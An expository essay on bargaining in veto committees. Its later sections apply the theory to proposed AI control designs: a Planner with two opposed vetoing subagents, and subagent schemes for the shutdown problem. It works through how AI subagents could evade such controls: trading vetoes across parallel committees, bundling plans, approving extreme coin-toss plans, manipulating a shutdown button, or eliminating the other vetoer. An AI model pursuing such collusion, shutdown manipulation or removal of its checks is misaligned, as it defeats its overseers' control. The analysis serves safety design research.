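Patience greatly slows A's takeover, and Nunnari found a similar difference in laboratory committees. But patient members also give more weight to the distant rounds in which they have almost nothing. As B and C themselves value present and future rounds, they lose about half of what they hold when δ is close to 1, and only a fifth when it is 0.5. They still do better than the members without a veto in *Voting and vetoing*, who earn zero, because here they start with shares that A has to compensate them for.

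### What holds in every equilibrium

This slide is only one equilibrium, but some of Nunnari's results hold in every subgame perfect equilibrium, including those where members respond to the whole history of play. A's average payoff still has a floor, but the floor is now A's current share, so it rises each time A gains. B and C have a much weaker guarantee, because each can protect its share only in rounds when it is the proposer. In other rounds, A and the third member may take that share away. Once A has everything, the division can no longer change.

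If δ is below 0.6, no other division can last. Suppose δ = 0.5 and the current division is 40, 30 and 30. A offers C 59 units, keeps 41 and leaves B with nothing. In the worst case, C keeps its 59 units only until somebody else proposes, and gets nothing from then on. That is worth an average of 35.4 per round, more than the 30 C would get if the old division lasted forever. C therefore accepts, and A is permanently one unit better off. No punishment that B and C agree on can make them keep a promise to reject such offers.

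With δ = 0.75, C's worst case is worth only 19.7, so the argument no longer works. Nunnari shows that when δ is above about 0.68, some divisions that give all three members something can also last in equilibrium. Suppose δ is 0.95, the committee starts at 40, 30 and 30, and everyone expects any departure from this division to start the slide. Even an offer of all 100 units would be worth an average of only 28.8 per round to C, so C refuses whatever A offers. As δ approaches 1, any division that gives B and C equal shares of more than 25 each can last this way, which leaves A with less than half.

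Such an equilibrium has a sharp jump, since a division of 40, 30 and 30 never changes but the slide begins at 41, 30 and 29. Nunnari also considers equilibria without jumps, in which a small change in the division has only a small effect on what members can expect. He adds a consistency condition, roughly that a proposer who prefers one proposal to another still prefers it when the fallback changes. Under these two conditions, the only lasting outcome for every δ below 1 is that A takes everything, as long as A sometimes proposes.

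Much therefore depends on how B and C react to a small loss. They can resist if they treat the loss of one unit as the first of many, but if they consider only that unit, A can take it and then the next. Nunnari sets aside strategies that depend on history because they are implausible in large legislatures, where members come and go and coordination is difficult. That reason is weaker for a small committee with permanent members and a full record of past votes.

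### When members without a veto protect each other

Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2017), in *Political Economy of Redistribution*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a similar problem. In their model, a committee divides a limited number of indivisible units among its members and, as before, each division stands until the committee replaces it. In one example, five members share ten units. Only member 5 has a veto, and member 5 makes all the proposals. A change needs three votes. Members 1 to 4 start with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units respectively, and member 5 starts with none.

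If the first agreement were final, member 5 would get the votes of members 1 and 2 by leaving their units alone, and take the 7 units that members 3 and 4 hold. With a moving fallback, that agreement would leave members 3 and 4 with nothing to lose, and they would help member 5 take the rest. Members 1 and 2 foresee this and vote no, although the first proposal would not take any of their units. In this example, a division lasts only if three of the four members without a veto hold equal amounts and the fourth holds nothing. Those three might end up with 3 units each, and member 5 with 1.

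If a committee has n members and a change needs k votes, any n − k + 1 members can block it. Diermeier and colleagues prove that in every lasting division, the members without a veto form groups of exactly n − k + 1, everyone in a group holds the same amount, and anyone left over has nothing. If one member suffers a loss, others who are equally rich or richer also lose in the redistribution that follows, so they have a reason to defend that member, while poorer members may not. In the committee of A, B and C, a division would last whenever B and C hold the same amount, even if that is only 1 unit each.

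Diermeier and colleagues disagree with Nunnari partly because in their model A cannot take less than a whole unit at a time. They assume that δ is greater than 1 − 1/(b + 2), where b is the number of units. With ten units, δ must exceed 0.917, and with a hundred, 0.990. If the units become smaller while the members' patience stays the same, the condition eventually fails. They acknowledge that veto holders could then take everything in the long run, unless the members also meet more often. Mutual protection is therefore more plausible for seats or permissions than for money, which a committee can divide very finely.

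The other reason is that Diermeier and colleagues consider only equilibria in which a round's outcome does not depend on who proposes, or in what order. Without this restriction, Nunnari finds an equilibrium in which A takes everything even though the units are indivisible and the members are patient. Suppose A, B and C hold one unit each and δ is 0.85. A keeps its own unit and offers the other two to B or C, chosen at random. If the offer goes to B, B accepts, because it averages 0.42 per round by accepting and 0.40 by refusing. B would get 1 per round if the equal division lasted, but it expects that division to be replaced in the next round even if it refuses, perhaps by one that favours C.

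B can expect as much as 0.42 because it keeps its two units whenever it proposes. If the outcome could not depend on the proposer, A would get everything in the next round, with C's vote. B would then have two units for one round and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.3, so it would rather keep its single unit permanently. Diermeier and colleagues defend their restriction by arguing that equilibria tied to a particular order of proposals are fragile. But Nunnari's example chooses the proposer at random, so the restriction also excludes equilibria that don't rely on a particular order. In both accounts, B's decision depends on what it expects C to do.

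Anesi and Duggan (2015), in *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players*, get a related result for patient committees with a finite number of options and at least one veto holder who can propose. They don't require independence from the order of proposals. The options that last are those in a von Neumann–Morgenstern solution, a set in which no option beats another and each option outside the set loses to some option in it. Diermeier and colleagues use a version of the same idea. Anesi and Duggan's result assumes that members are never indifferent between two options, but a member who gets nothing under either of two divisions is indifferent between them.

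### Giving more members a veto

Adding a second veto holder can make matters worse for everyone else. In the five-member example, suppose members 1 to 4 hold 3, 3, 3 and 0 units, member 5 holds 1, and member 1 now receives a veto too. Member 1 no longer needs the others' protection, so it has no reason to protect them. The division becomes unstable, and the committee may move to one in which member 1 has 4 units, member 5 has 3 and the others have 1 each. Members 2 and 3 would then have lost two thirds of their holdings. Diermeier and colleagues prove that when a member gains a veto, a stable division remains stable only if that member had nothing. Requiring four votes instead of three can also start a redistribution, because two members are then enough to protect each other and can abandon the third.

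In Nunnari's model, adding a second veto holder can make an agent without a veto lose everything in one vote instead of gradually. Suppose A, B and C hold 40, 40 and 20 units. A and B both have vetoes, only they can propose, and their two votes are enough to pass a proposal. With δ = 0.75, A would propose 52.5 for itself, 47.5 for B and nothing for C. B requires a share of C's units because it can gain nothing later, when A and B can only block each other. C can't stop the proposal because A and B no longer need its vote.

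When every member has a veto, no member can gradually take the others' shares. *Bargaining in standing committees with an endogenous default* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2015) compares a committee that can always amend its last decision with one that stops bargaining at the first agreement. Under unanimity, each member's payoff is the same in both committees in every Markov equilibrium. Once the members have divided the whole sum, any change would reduce someone's share, and that member would veto it.

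Suppose three members start with nothing and divide 100 units per round, and each is equally likely to propose. A member who refuses the first offer gets nothing in that round and can expect a third of the total from the next round on. With δ = 0.75, refusing is worth 25 units per round, so the first proposer offers 25 to each of the others and keeps 50. With δ = 0.99, the offers rise to 33 and the proposer keeps 34, so patience makes the division more equal under unanimity. But the division is then permanent. If it is unequal because the members were impatient when they agreed, or because they started from an unfair fallback, any member who benefits from it can veto a change.

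Anesi and Seidmann also find a large class of equilibria that are inefficient when members differ in patience. Presumably the impatient members would prefer more now and less later, and the patient ones the reverse. With a moving fallback, a member who receives a large share early could refuse to give it up later.

### How vetoes can block worthwhile experiments

Anesi and Bowen (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, argue against veto rights on the ground that a committee that cannot easily change its decisions may also be unable to learn from them. In each round of their model, the committee chooses between a safe policy and a risky reform that is either good or bad. A good reform succeeds occasionally and a bad one never does, so members become more pessimistic each time they try the reform without success. The committee as a whole does best by trying the reform until the probability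 that it is good falls to a certain cutoff, and then stopping.

Members gain different amounts from success and from the safe policy, so they disagree about when to stop. They can tax these gains up to a fixed limit and share the revenue. If they cannot tax, they almost never follow the best plan. If no member has a veto, any tax limit above zero allows an equilibrium in which they follow it, provided the rounds are short enough. All members but one share the tax revenue, and whoever departs from the plan risks being the one left out next time.

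The others cannot put the same pressure on a veto holder, because it can insist on the current policy whatever they threaten. Suppose A alone has a veto, and the safe policy yields 1 per year to each of A, B and C. A success is worth 3 to A and 1.5 to each of the others. A good reform succeeds at a rate of 2/3 per year, and the members discount future payoffs at 2/3 per year. The committee should stop the reform when the probability that it is good falls to 0.6. At that point the reform yields 2.4 per year in total, compared with 3 from the safe policy. But A expects 1.2 from the reform and only 1 from the safe policy, so it vetoes the return to the safe policy. If the limit on taxes is below 6.25 per cent, the others cannot compensate A enough for it to agree.

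A veto holder that gains little from success can likewise prevent a good experiment from starting. Fear of being unable to stop the experiment can have the same effect even where nobody has a veto. In an earlier version, *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution and Voting Rules*, Anesi and Bowen (2018) give the example of a five-member committee that needs four votes for any change and cannot redistribute. Three members want a short experiment and two want to continue almost indefinitely. Once the reform is in force, those two can block its repeal, so the committee never tries it, although a short experiment would benefit all five. Under unanimity, one such member would be enough to cause this problem.

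Without a veto, the best plan is only one possible equilibrium, and Anesi and Bowen point out that others are worse. The plan also leaves one member without any of the tax revenue, possibly permanently. Both points weaken the case against vetoes, and a designer who wants to protect each member as well as the total may still prefer universal vetoes.

### Taking away the power to propose

Another remedy is to let A keep its veto but stop it from making proposals. If A only proposes less often, the slide is slower but ends in the same place. With δ = 0.75, if A proposes in one round out of twenty instead of one out of three, it must give its partner 59 per cent of what it takes from the other member, instead of 50 per cent. The others then fall from 70 units to below 1 in about 160 rounds on average, up from 21. Most of this delay comes from A having fewer turns, because its partner's share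 rises only slightly.

Nunnari shows that if A can never propose, it keeps exactly its initial share in every round, at least in equilibria without jumps that also meet his consistency condition. A can block any cut to its share, and neither B nor C has a reason to offer it more. A committee that decides by veto over many rounds can guard against a gradual takeover by barring the veto holder from proposing, which leaves the veto holder's own protection intact.

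However, it protects B and C only as a pair. From a split of 40, 40 and 20, B would propose 40, 60 and 0 on its turn, and C would later propose 40, 0 and 60. Both have to be able to propose, because a sole proposer could keep all 60 units permanently. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) finds that a sole proposer gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium of its model, even though the voters look ahead. If B were the sole proposer in the committee of three, A's veto would still limit what B could take, but C would have no such protection.

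The safeguard also depends on A voting yes when a proposal leaves its share unchanged. When the division is 40, 60 and 0, C needs A's vote to take B's units. A loses nothing by refusing, so it might refuse until C offers it 41. B could later win A's vote by offering 42, and A would increase its share without ever making a proposal. The equilibria behind Nunnari's result exclude this kind of bidding, but members who remember which offers A turned down could gradually start doing it.

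## A proposed AI committee with two opposed vetoes

In Nunnari's model, a veto holder that cannot propose keeps what it has but takes nothing from the others. Alexander Bistagne, an independent researcher, also separates proposing from vetoing in *Control by Committee*, a design for an AI system made of three agents. Only the Planner can propose a plan, and only the Wanter and the Unwanter can veto it. If both of them sign the plan, the system carries it out. If either vetoes it, the system takes a null action, which is meant to be safe but useless.

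### How the committee makes one decision

The designer chooses a target event T, such as a warehouse clearing its backlog by Friday, and two numbers w and n between 0 and 1. The table shows what each member receives.

| Member | Null action | Plan runs and T happens | Plan runs and T does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wanter | w | 1 | 0 |
| Unwanter | 1 − n | 0 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that T happens if the plan runs. The Wanter expects q from signing and w from a veto, so it signs if q is above w. The Unwanter expects 1 − q from signing and 1 − n from a veto, so it signs if q is below n. A plan therefore passes only if q lies between w and n. With w = 0.4 and n = 0.6, a plan with q = 0.5 gives each vetoer 0.5, compared with 0.4 from the null action. The Planner receives 1 from any plan that runs, so it has no reason to raise or lower q once the plan can pass.

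Bistagne wants the committee to be a mild optimiser, which pursues a goal only up to a point. An ordinary optimiser might spend enormous resources to raise the chance of T from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but the Unwanter would veto any such plan. Bistagne believes that q will fall between w and n as the committee becomes smarter and more powerful, though he asked readers whether the design is a mild optimiser.

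Each vetoer's utility function depends only on the chance of T. Suppose the Planner proposes to toss a fair coin, make T certain if it lands heads, and do whatever it takes to prevent T if it lands tails. The chance of T is 0.5, so both vetoers sign, regardless of how much force the plan uses or what else it damages.

The limits also apply to what each vetoer believes. If the Wanter thinks a plan has a 90 per cent chance of producing T and the Unwanter thinks it has a 10 per cent chance, both sign, although at least one of them is badly wrong. Better judgement would make such disagreements rarer, which is one reason to expect smarter members to stay closer to the intended range. But the Planner gains from any plan that passes, so if it cannot find a moderate one, it has a reason to look for one the vetoers misjudge.

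Bistagne expected the main criticism to be "disassembly risk." His post does not define the term, but it presumably means that the committee could stop functioning because a member removes another or gets around the voting procedure. He later proposed a further step, turning the committee into a modified learning problem, which he considered a stronger approach.

### The same committee over many rounds

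Bistagne's post covers a single decision. The calculations below are new and apply his utility functions to repeated decisions, with the same discount factor δ for every member.

The vetoes still limit the average outcome. If every plan runs, the Wanter's average payoff equals the discounted average of q. With a fixed fallback, the Wanter's floor keeps this average at or above w in any equilibrium, and the Unwanter's floor keeps it at or below n. But single plans can fall well outside these limits.

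The most extreme pattern alternates between plans that make T certain (q = 1) and plans that rule it out (q = 0). A vetoer whose turn it is to lose gets 0 now, 1 in the next round, 0 in the one after, and so on. Its average payoff is

(1 − δ)(δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + …) = δ/(1 + δ).

Suppose that any veto leads to the null action forever. The Wanter then averages w after refusing, and the Unwanter averages 1 − n. Both will accept their turn to lose if δ/(1 + δ) is at least as large as both w and 1 − n. With w = 0.4 and n = 0.6, δ must be at least 2/3.

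That threat is hard to believe when moderate plans are available, because the Planner gets nothing from the null action and has every reason to keep proposing plans with q = 0.5, which benefit both vetoers. A milder and more plausible response to a veto is that the committee takes the null action once and then returns to plans with q = 1/2. In that case, the Wanter takes its turn at losing if

δ/(1 + δ) ≥ (1 − δ)w + δ/2,

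which simplifies to δ/(2(1 + δ)) ≥ w. The Unwanter's condition is the same with 1 − n in place of w. The left side is always below 1/4, so no amount of patience makes full alternation possible with limits of 0.4 and 0.6. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, it becomes possible at δ = 2/3.

Patience doesn't help much because the vetoers lose little by returning to moderate plans. A vetoer that accepts a loss now averages 1/(1 + δ) from the next round on, which approaches 1/2 as δ approaches 1. Its gain per round over moderate plans shrinks as the members become more patient, and the total value of that gain today is always below 1/4.

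Less extreme patterns are easier to sustain. If w and 1 − n are equal and a veto brings back plans with q = 1/2, members can approve plans up to 1 + δ times as far from 1/2 as a single decision allows. Repetition can therefore at most double the width of the range, and no other pattern of plans makes it wider under this threat. The table shows the lowest and highest q that the vetoers can approve.

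| Discount factor | Limits 0.4 and 0.6, veto brings back q = 1/2 | Limits 0.4 and 0.6, veto means null action forever | Limits 0.2 and 0.8, veto brings back q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-shot game) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

### Why the vetoers have little reason to alternate

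Even where alternation is possible, it gives the vetoers no joint gain over moderate plans. Once a plan runs, the Wanter expects q and the Unwanter expects 1 − q, so their expectations always sum to 1. With δ = 2/3, alternation gives 0.6 to whichever vetoer wins first and 0.4 to the other, while running a moderate plan with q = 1/2 every round gives each of them 0.5. The vetoer who would lose first therefore prefers the moderate plans. If a coin toss decides who wins first, each expects 0.5, the same as under the moderate plans.

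This is the main difference from the committees that trade vetoes in Macé and Treibich's theory, where approving everything makes each member better off. If moderate plans are the baseline, alternation does not meet Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion, because the two vetoers cannot both do better than they would under those plans.

The protection disappears if the Planner often fails to find a moderate plan. Suppose it finds a plan with q = 1/2 in some rounds, and in the others has only a plan with q = 1 or q = 0, each equally likely. Vetoers who vote sincerely reject the extreme plans, and with limits of 0.4 and 0.6, the resulting null action gives each of them 0.4 in those rounds. Approving every extreme plan would give each an average of 0.5. The threat of returning to sincere voting is now credible and strong enough to keep both vetoers approving the extreme plans.

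The vetoers must be more patient to approve everything when moderate plans are more common. If there are no moderate plans, they can do so once δ reaches 0.8. This threshold rises to 0.89 if half the rounds bring a moderate plan, and to 0.98 if nine in ten do. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, the three thresholds fall to 0.4, 0.57 and 0.87, because the null action is worth less to each vetoer. The design is therefore weakest when moderate plans are scarce, which is also when vetoes are most needed to stop extreme plans.

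Unequal stakes give the vetoers another reason to trade. Suppose T matters three times as much as usual to the Wanter in half of the rounds and three times as much to the Unwanter in the other half, with the null action's value scaled to match. Steady plans with q = 1/2 then give each vetoer an average of 1 per round. If each instead gets its way when it cares more, the average rises to 1.5. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, a vetoer that gives way loses 0.4 now and gains 0.5 per round later, so a δ of 0.44 is enough to sustain the trade even if the only consequence of a veto is a return to moderate plans.

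Differences in patience can have a similar effect. If δ is 0.5 for the Wanter and 0.9 for the Unwanter, both would do better with one plan at q = 1 followed by plans at q = 0.42 than with a steady q = 1/2. The Wanter would average 0.71 and the Unwanter 0.52, although the Wanter would later have to accept the plans at q = 0.42 rather than hold out for better ones. Members could also trade if they had dealings outside the committee, for example on a second committee with a different target.

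A designer who wants to keep the protection would therefore need to hold the stakes steady, give both vetoers the same patience and ensure that moderate plans are usually available. Narrow limits also help against alternation, but they leave fewer plans that can pass. None of these measures addresses the coin-toss plan, because it passes even in a single decision.

### What a committee of vetoers prefers

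Bistagne's design belongs to a wider discussion about treating one AI system as a committee of subagents, which are parts that each have their own goals. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) connects such committees with incomplete preferences. A system has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it prefers neither and keeps whichever it has.

In his example, a committee must agree unanimously before it changes its pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will add either topping to a plain cheese pizza, and the missing topping to a pizza that has only one. But they never swap one topping for the other, because one member always objects. They are not indifferent between the two toppings, since an indifferent committee would be willing to swap back and forth.

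Wentworth argues that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. The minimum number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two in the pizza example. Nobody can drain such a committee of resources by leading it through a cycle of trades, because every member must be at least as well off after each trade.

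A veto in the pizza committee preserves whatever the committee currently holds, so its fallback can change from round to round. Bistagne's committee returns to the same null action after every veto, but its preferences are also incomplete. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both vetoers prefer a plan with q = 1/2 to the null action, but they disagree about whether a plan with q = 1 is better or worse than either.

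### Contracts to give up vetoes

Wentworth had concluded that nothing was inherently wrong with such preferences, but he later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that a committee with incomplete preferences often misses gains that its members could secure by agreeing in advance to waive some vetoes. Its example uses two people, John and David, who value five pizzas as follows.

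| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could sign a contract in which John waives his veto on the first change and David waives his on the second.

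Suppose half the time they hold mushroom and can only switch to anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and can only switch to pepperoni. Without a contract, John averages 1.5 and David 2. If both waive their vetoes, they still get anchovy half the time, but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. This raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5.

The contract has to change if one opportunity is more common than the other. If they hold mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy the rest, waiving both vetoes reduces David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he gives up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David waives his veto with a probability of only one third, they have anchovy as often as before. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

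Wentworth and Lorell claim that such an improvement is available whenever the system prefers option B to option A but has no preference between either of them and a third option, C. They call this strong incompleteness. Without it, they argue, a utility function can describe the preferences, so members who can sign any contract will end up acting as a single utility maximiser unless their bargaining breaks down.

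Bistagne's committee fits this pattern, with the null action as A, a plan with q = 1/2 as B and a plan with q = 1 as C. Whether its members can gain from a contract depends on the plans they expect. If the Planner always has a moderate plan, the vetoers' payoffs already sum to 1 and a contract cannot improve both. But if the only available plan will have q = 1 or q = 0, and neither vetoer yet knows which, then vetoers with limits of 0.4 and 0.6 would both sign a contract to approve it, since each would expect 0.5 instead of 0.4. A binding contract would remove the limits in a single decision, so the vetoers would not need to be patient.

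Wentworth and Lorell's argument, unlike vote trading in a repeated committee, needs no threat of a breakdown, but it assumes that members will honour the contract when it is their turn to lose. It also assumes that John and David agree on how likely each opportunity is. If they disagree, they may not find terms that both accept, although bets or insurance might help.

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch. They also note that its members, oddly, ignore the future when they vote on a trade but consider it when they sign the contract. They suggest that this could happen if a designer or a training process chooses the members' preferences in advance. Otherwise the argument would need members who look ahead throughout, and their contracts would probably have to set out a policy that adapts as circumstances change.

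### Can foresight replace the contract?

One reply is that a system that looks ahead can avoid missed gains without completing its preferences. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule under which an agent compares whole plans and picks any acceptable one that no other available plan strictly beats. Suppose an agent with John and David's combined preferences holds mushroom and knows it can switch to anchovy and then to pepperoni. It rules out keeping mushroom because switching twice would get it pepperoni, which it prefers, but it may stop at anchovy or continue to pepperoni.

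Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never chooses a plan if it prefers another available one, including under uncertainty. He also considers whether the agent's preferences might gradually become complete in practice, which he calls trammelling. When the agent does not know which choices lie ahead, trammelling occurs only if new options appear. Even then, the number of options the agent cannot compare permanently limits how far trammelling can go.

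The results are stronger for a single agent than for a committee whose members have separate vetoes. If John lets the committee switch to anchovy, David can then veto the switch to pepperoni, since he prefers anchovy. John foresees this and vetoes the first switch. Even with perfect foresight, they can miss the gain unless a contract binds David or he values John's future cooperation. Petersen's rule describes what the committee as a whole should choose but does not give each member a reason to follow it.

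In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one commenter objects that even for a single agent, the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan. Petersen replies that several plans were acceptable at that point, so following one of them does not show that the agent preferred it. But if the chosen plan includes an extreme action, it makes little difference to the people it affects that the agent could equally well have chosen another plan.

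Short-sightedness weakens the case for contracts in a different way. A committee that never notices the second trade does not know it missed anything, so its members have no reason to sign a contract. The pressure to complete its preferences must then come from someone who can see the missed gains, such as a designer. A contract is also useless if one of the necessary trades never comes up. John gains nothing by accepting anchovy if nobody will ever offer pepperoni for it.

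### Two vetoes and a shutdown button

The dispute matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proposed using incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem. The problem is to build an agent that shuts down when its operators press a button and does not try to influence whether they press it. His proposal relies on the agent having no preference between being shut down earlier and later. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) describes how trammelling could defeat the proposal. An agent might refuse any overall shift between two groups of outcomes but still manipulate the button to improve the outcomes within one group.

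*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes a design that resembles Bistagne's. One subagent pursues the system's normal goal and the other pursues shutdown. They must agree on every action, and a veto by either leads to a default action. The first subagent plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, and the second plans as if somebody will.

These opposite assumptions lead the subagents to trade their vetoes. The first agrees to hand over control if somebody presses the button, because it treats that case as impossible, and the second agrees to hand over control if nobody does. Once it is known whether the button was pressed, one of them controls the system completely. Until then, each can veto any action it expects to be worse than the default, which should stop the system from creating a successor that ignores the button.

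In Bistagne's committee, by contrast, opposite beliefs about T would defeat the design, because both vetoers would sign plans outside the limits. Wentworth and Lorell use the same kind of disagreement to make the trade safe, so their subagents must keep acting on assumptions that the evidence may contradict. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* notes that such a system could lose money betting on the button against anyone with more realistic beliefs.

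Another difficulty is that if the default action is to do nothing, the subagent that wants shutdown may be content with it and veto everything. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this subagent must be able to get something better than the default. Bistagne's utility functions meet this condition, since the null action is worth w to the Wanter and 1 − n to the Unwanter, and each can get more from a plan that suits it.

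Even if both subagents want an agreement, the vetoes do not determine which agreement they reach. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* suggests giving most of the bargaining power to the subagent with the normal goal, but one commenter doubts that this is possible while the other subagent can threaten to veto everything until it gets an equal share. Bistagne's committee has the same weakness. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, a Wanter that vetoes a plan with q = 0.5 loses 0.1 in that round. If the veto raises q to just under 0.6 in all later rounds, the Wanter gains almost 0.1 in each of them, so it benefits overall when δ is somewhat above 1/2. The Unwanter can make the opposite demand, and if neither gives way, the committee takes the null action every time.

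A fixed bargaining formula would prevent such standoffs but might not make the system safe. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* (2024) examines a system that maximises the product of the two subagents' utilities. In Bistagne's committee, such a rule would choose the midpoint of the limits if applied to gains over the null action, a seemingly moderate result. In the shutdown problem, however, the system in the paper gains by manipulating the button unless it expects the same value whether or not somebody presses it.

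Suppose the product is worth 0.3 if somebody presses the button and 0.6 if nobody does, and each case is equally likely. The expected value is 0.45. The system would accept a loss of 0.02 in either case to reduce the chance of a press to 20 per cent, because the expected value after the loss would be 0.52. This analysis leaves out Wentworth and Lorell's assumption that each subagent treats the button's state as settled, so it does not refute their design.

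Adding more vetoers to control more kinds of behaviour makes it harder for any plan to pass. Another commenter on the shutdown proposal notes that with enough subagents, a veto is nearly certain even if each one has only a small chance of objecting. If 500 subagents each veto 1 per cent of plans independently, fewer than 1 plan in 100 passes.

Finally, a subagent might try to get rid of the other vetoer. Wentworth and Lorell leave open the problem of a subagent breaking out and acting independently, and a commenter argues that each subagent has an incentive to eliminate the other before anyone presses the button. In Bistagne's committee, removing the Unwanter could raise the Wanter's payoff from 0.5 to 1 per round, and the Unwanter would gain as much from removing the Wanter. With δ = 0.9, this gain is worth an immediate payoff of 5, ten times the per-round payoff from moderate plans. The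 more the vetoers value the future, the more they would sacrifice to break up the committee.

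## When many committees run in parallel

In a single committee of Bistagne's design, the Wanter and the Unwanter have little reason to trade vetoes while moderate plans are available, because whatever one wins the other loses. But an operator might run hundreds of such committees at once, perhaps with the same model in every seat. If two vetoers meet in more than one committee, each can concede where it has little at stake in return for getting its way where it has more.

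### Firms that meet in several markets

Economists have studied this problem in firms that compete in several markets, such as two airlines that share dozens of routes. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows when such contact helps firms collude. A firm keeps its prices high only if a price war would cost it more than the quick profit it could make by undercutting its rival. When firms meet in several markets, each can respond to a price cut in one market with a price war in all of them. Collusion then requires only that the total loss from the price wars exceed the total profit from undercutting, even if it doesn't in every single market.

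Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, illustrate this with two prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In both games, mutual cooperation pays each player 135 points and mutual defection pays 60. Defecting against a cooperator pays 144 in the easy game and 216 in the hard one. If a defection ends cooperation for good, players can keep cooperating when δ is at least

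(defector's payoff − 135)/(defector's payoff − 60),

which is 0.11 in the easy game and 0.52 in the hard one. Now suppose the same two players meet in both games and punish any defection in both. A defector then does best to defect in both at once, which gains 90 points now and costs 150 in every later round. Cooperation in both games needs a δ of only 0.375, because the easy game has deterrence to spare.

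If the two games are identical, pooling them doubles both the gain from defecting and the punishment for it, so the threshold for cooperation doesn't change. When the games differ, pooling can even do harm. With δ = 0.2, players who keep the games separate can still cooperate in the easier one, but players who punish every defection in both games can't cooperate in either.

Even a difference between markets may not be enough for multi-market contact to raise prices much. *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition* (Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga, 2021) finds that contact has a large potential effect only if one firm is more willing to keep prices high in one market and the other firm is more willing in another. The paper studied packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two firms lead both markets, and estimated that the potential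 effect was small. One likely reason is that brand strength was not split between the firms, with one stronger in hummus and the other in coffee.

*Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* (Spagnolo, 1999) shows that multimarket contact always helps collusion if each extra unit of profit matters less to a firm than the one before. Neubauer (1999) adds that contact can matter even between identical markets if they share costs or demand. Two identical committees that draw on one budget would be a similar case.

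### Two committees and one trade

The following example is new and uses Bistagne's payoffs with limits of 0.4 and 0.6. The same Wanter and Unwanter sit on committees A and B, and each committee has its own target event. The Wanter weights A at 3 and B at 1, and the Unwanter weights A at 1 and B at 3. As before, q is the chance that a plan brings about the target event.

| What happens in one round | Wanter | Unwanter |
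|---|---|---|
| Plans with q = 1/2 in both committees | 2 | 2 |
| q = 1 in A and q = 0 in B | 3 | 3 |
| Null action in both | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Unwanter gives way in A, Wanter vetoes in B | 3.4 | 1.2 |

If each vetoer concedes the committee it cares less about, both get 3 per round instead of 2. The Wanter could veto the plan in B and collect 3.4 once. Suppose the committees then return to moderate plans for good, which is a credible threat because both vetoers would sign those plans anyway. The Wanter gives way in B if

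3 ≥ 3.4(1 − δ) + 2δ, or δ ≥ 2/7,

and the Unwanter faces the same condition in A. When the stakes in a single committee varied from round to round, a similar trade needed a δ of 0.44. Here 0.29 is enough, because each vetoer receives its return favour in the same round.

The next table shows how the trade depends on how much more each vetoer cares about its favoured committee.

| Ratio of stakes | Gain over moderate plans | δ needed, limits 0.4 and 0.6 | δ needed, limits 0.2 and 0.8 |
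|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | trade fails | trade fails |
| 1.2 | 9% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

If the stakes are equal, vetoers who each concede one committee gain no more than they would from moderate plans. A veto still brings a one-off gain, so they won't keep to the trade, however patient they are. The trade also fails if both vetoers care three times as much about A, because the Unwanter still loses as much in A as the Wanter gains. The trade can work only if the vetoers disagree about which committee matters more, much as the firms that Eizenberg and colleagues study have to be strong in different markets.

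In effect, each vetoer ends up controlling one committee. The trade makes the target event certain in A and rules it out in B, so the people who lose are those who counted on both committees to stay moderate. If they are worse off, the trade is collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition. Firms can do something similar by staying out of each other's markets, a form of collusion that Byford and Gans (2014) study in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*.

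The vetoers do not need repetition if both plans come to the vote as one bundle. Each then gets 3 from the bundle and 1.6 from the null action, so it signs. Equal stakes no longer prevent this. With a weight of 1 on each committee, each vetoer gets 1 from the bundle and 0.8 from the null action, so the bundle passes even though moderate plans would be just as good for both. When stakes are equal, a vote on a bundle limits only the average of q across the committees. An operator who wants the limits to apply to every plan has to put each plan to a separate vote.

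### Many committees even out bad luck

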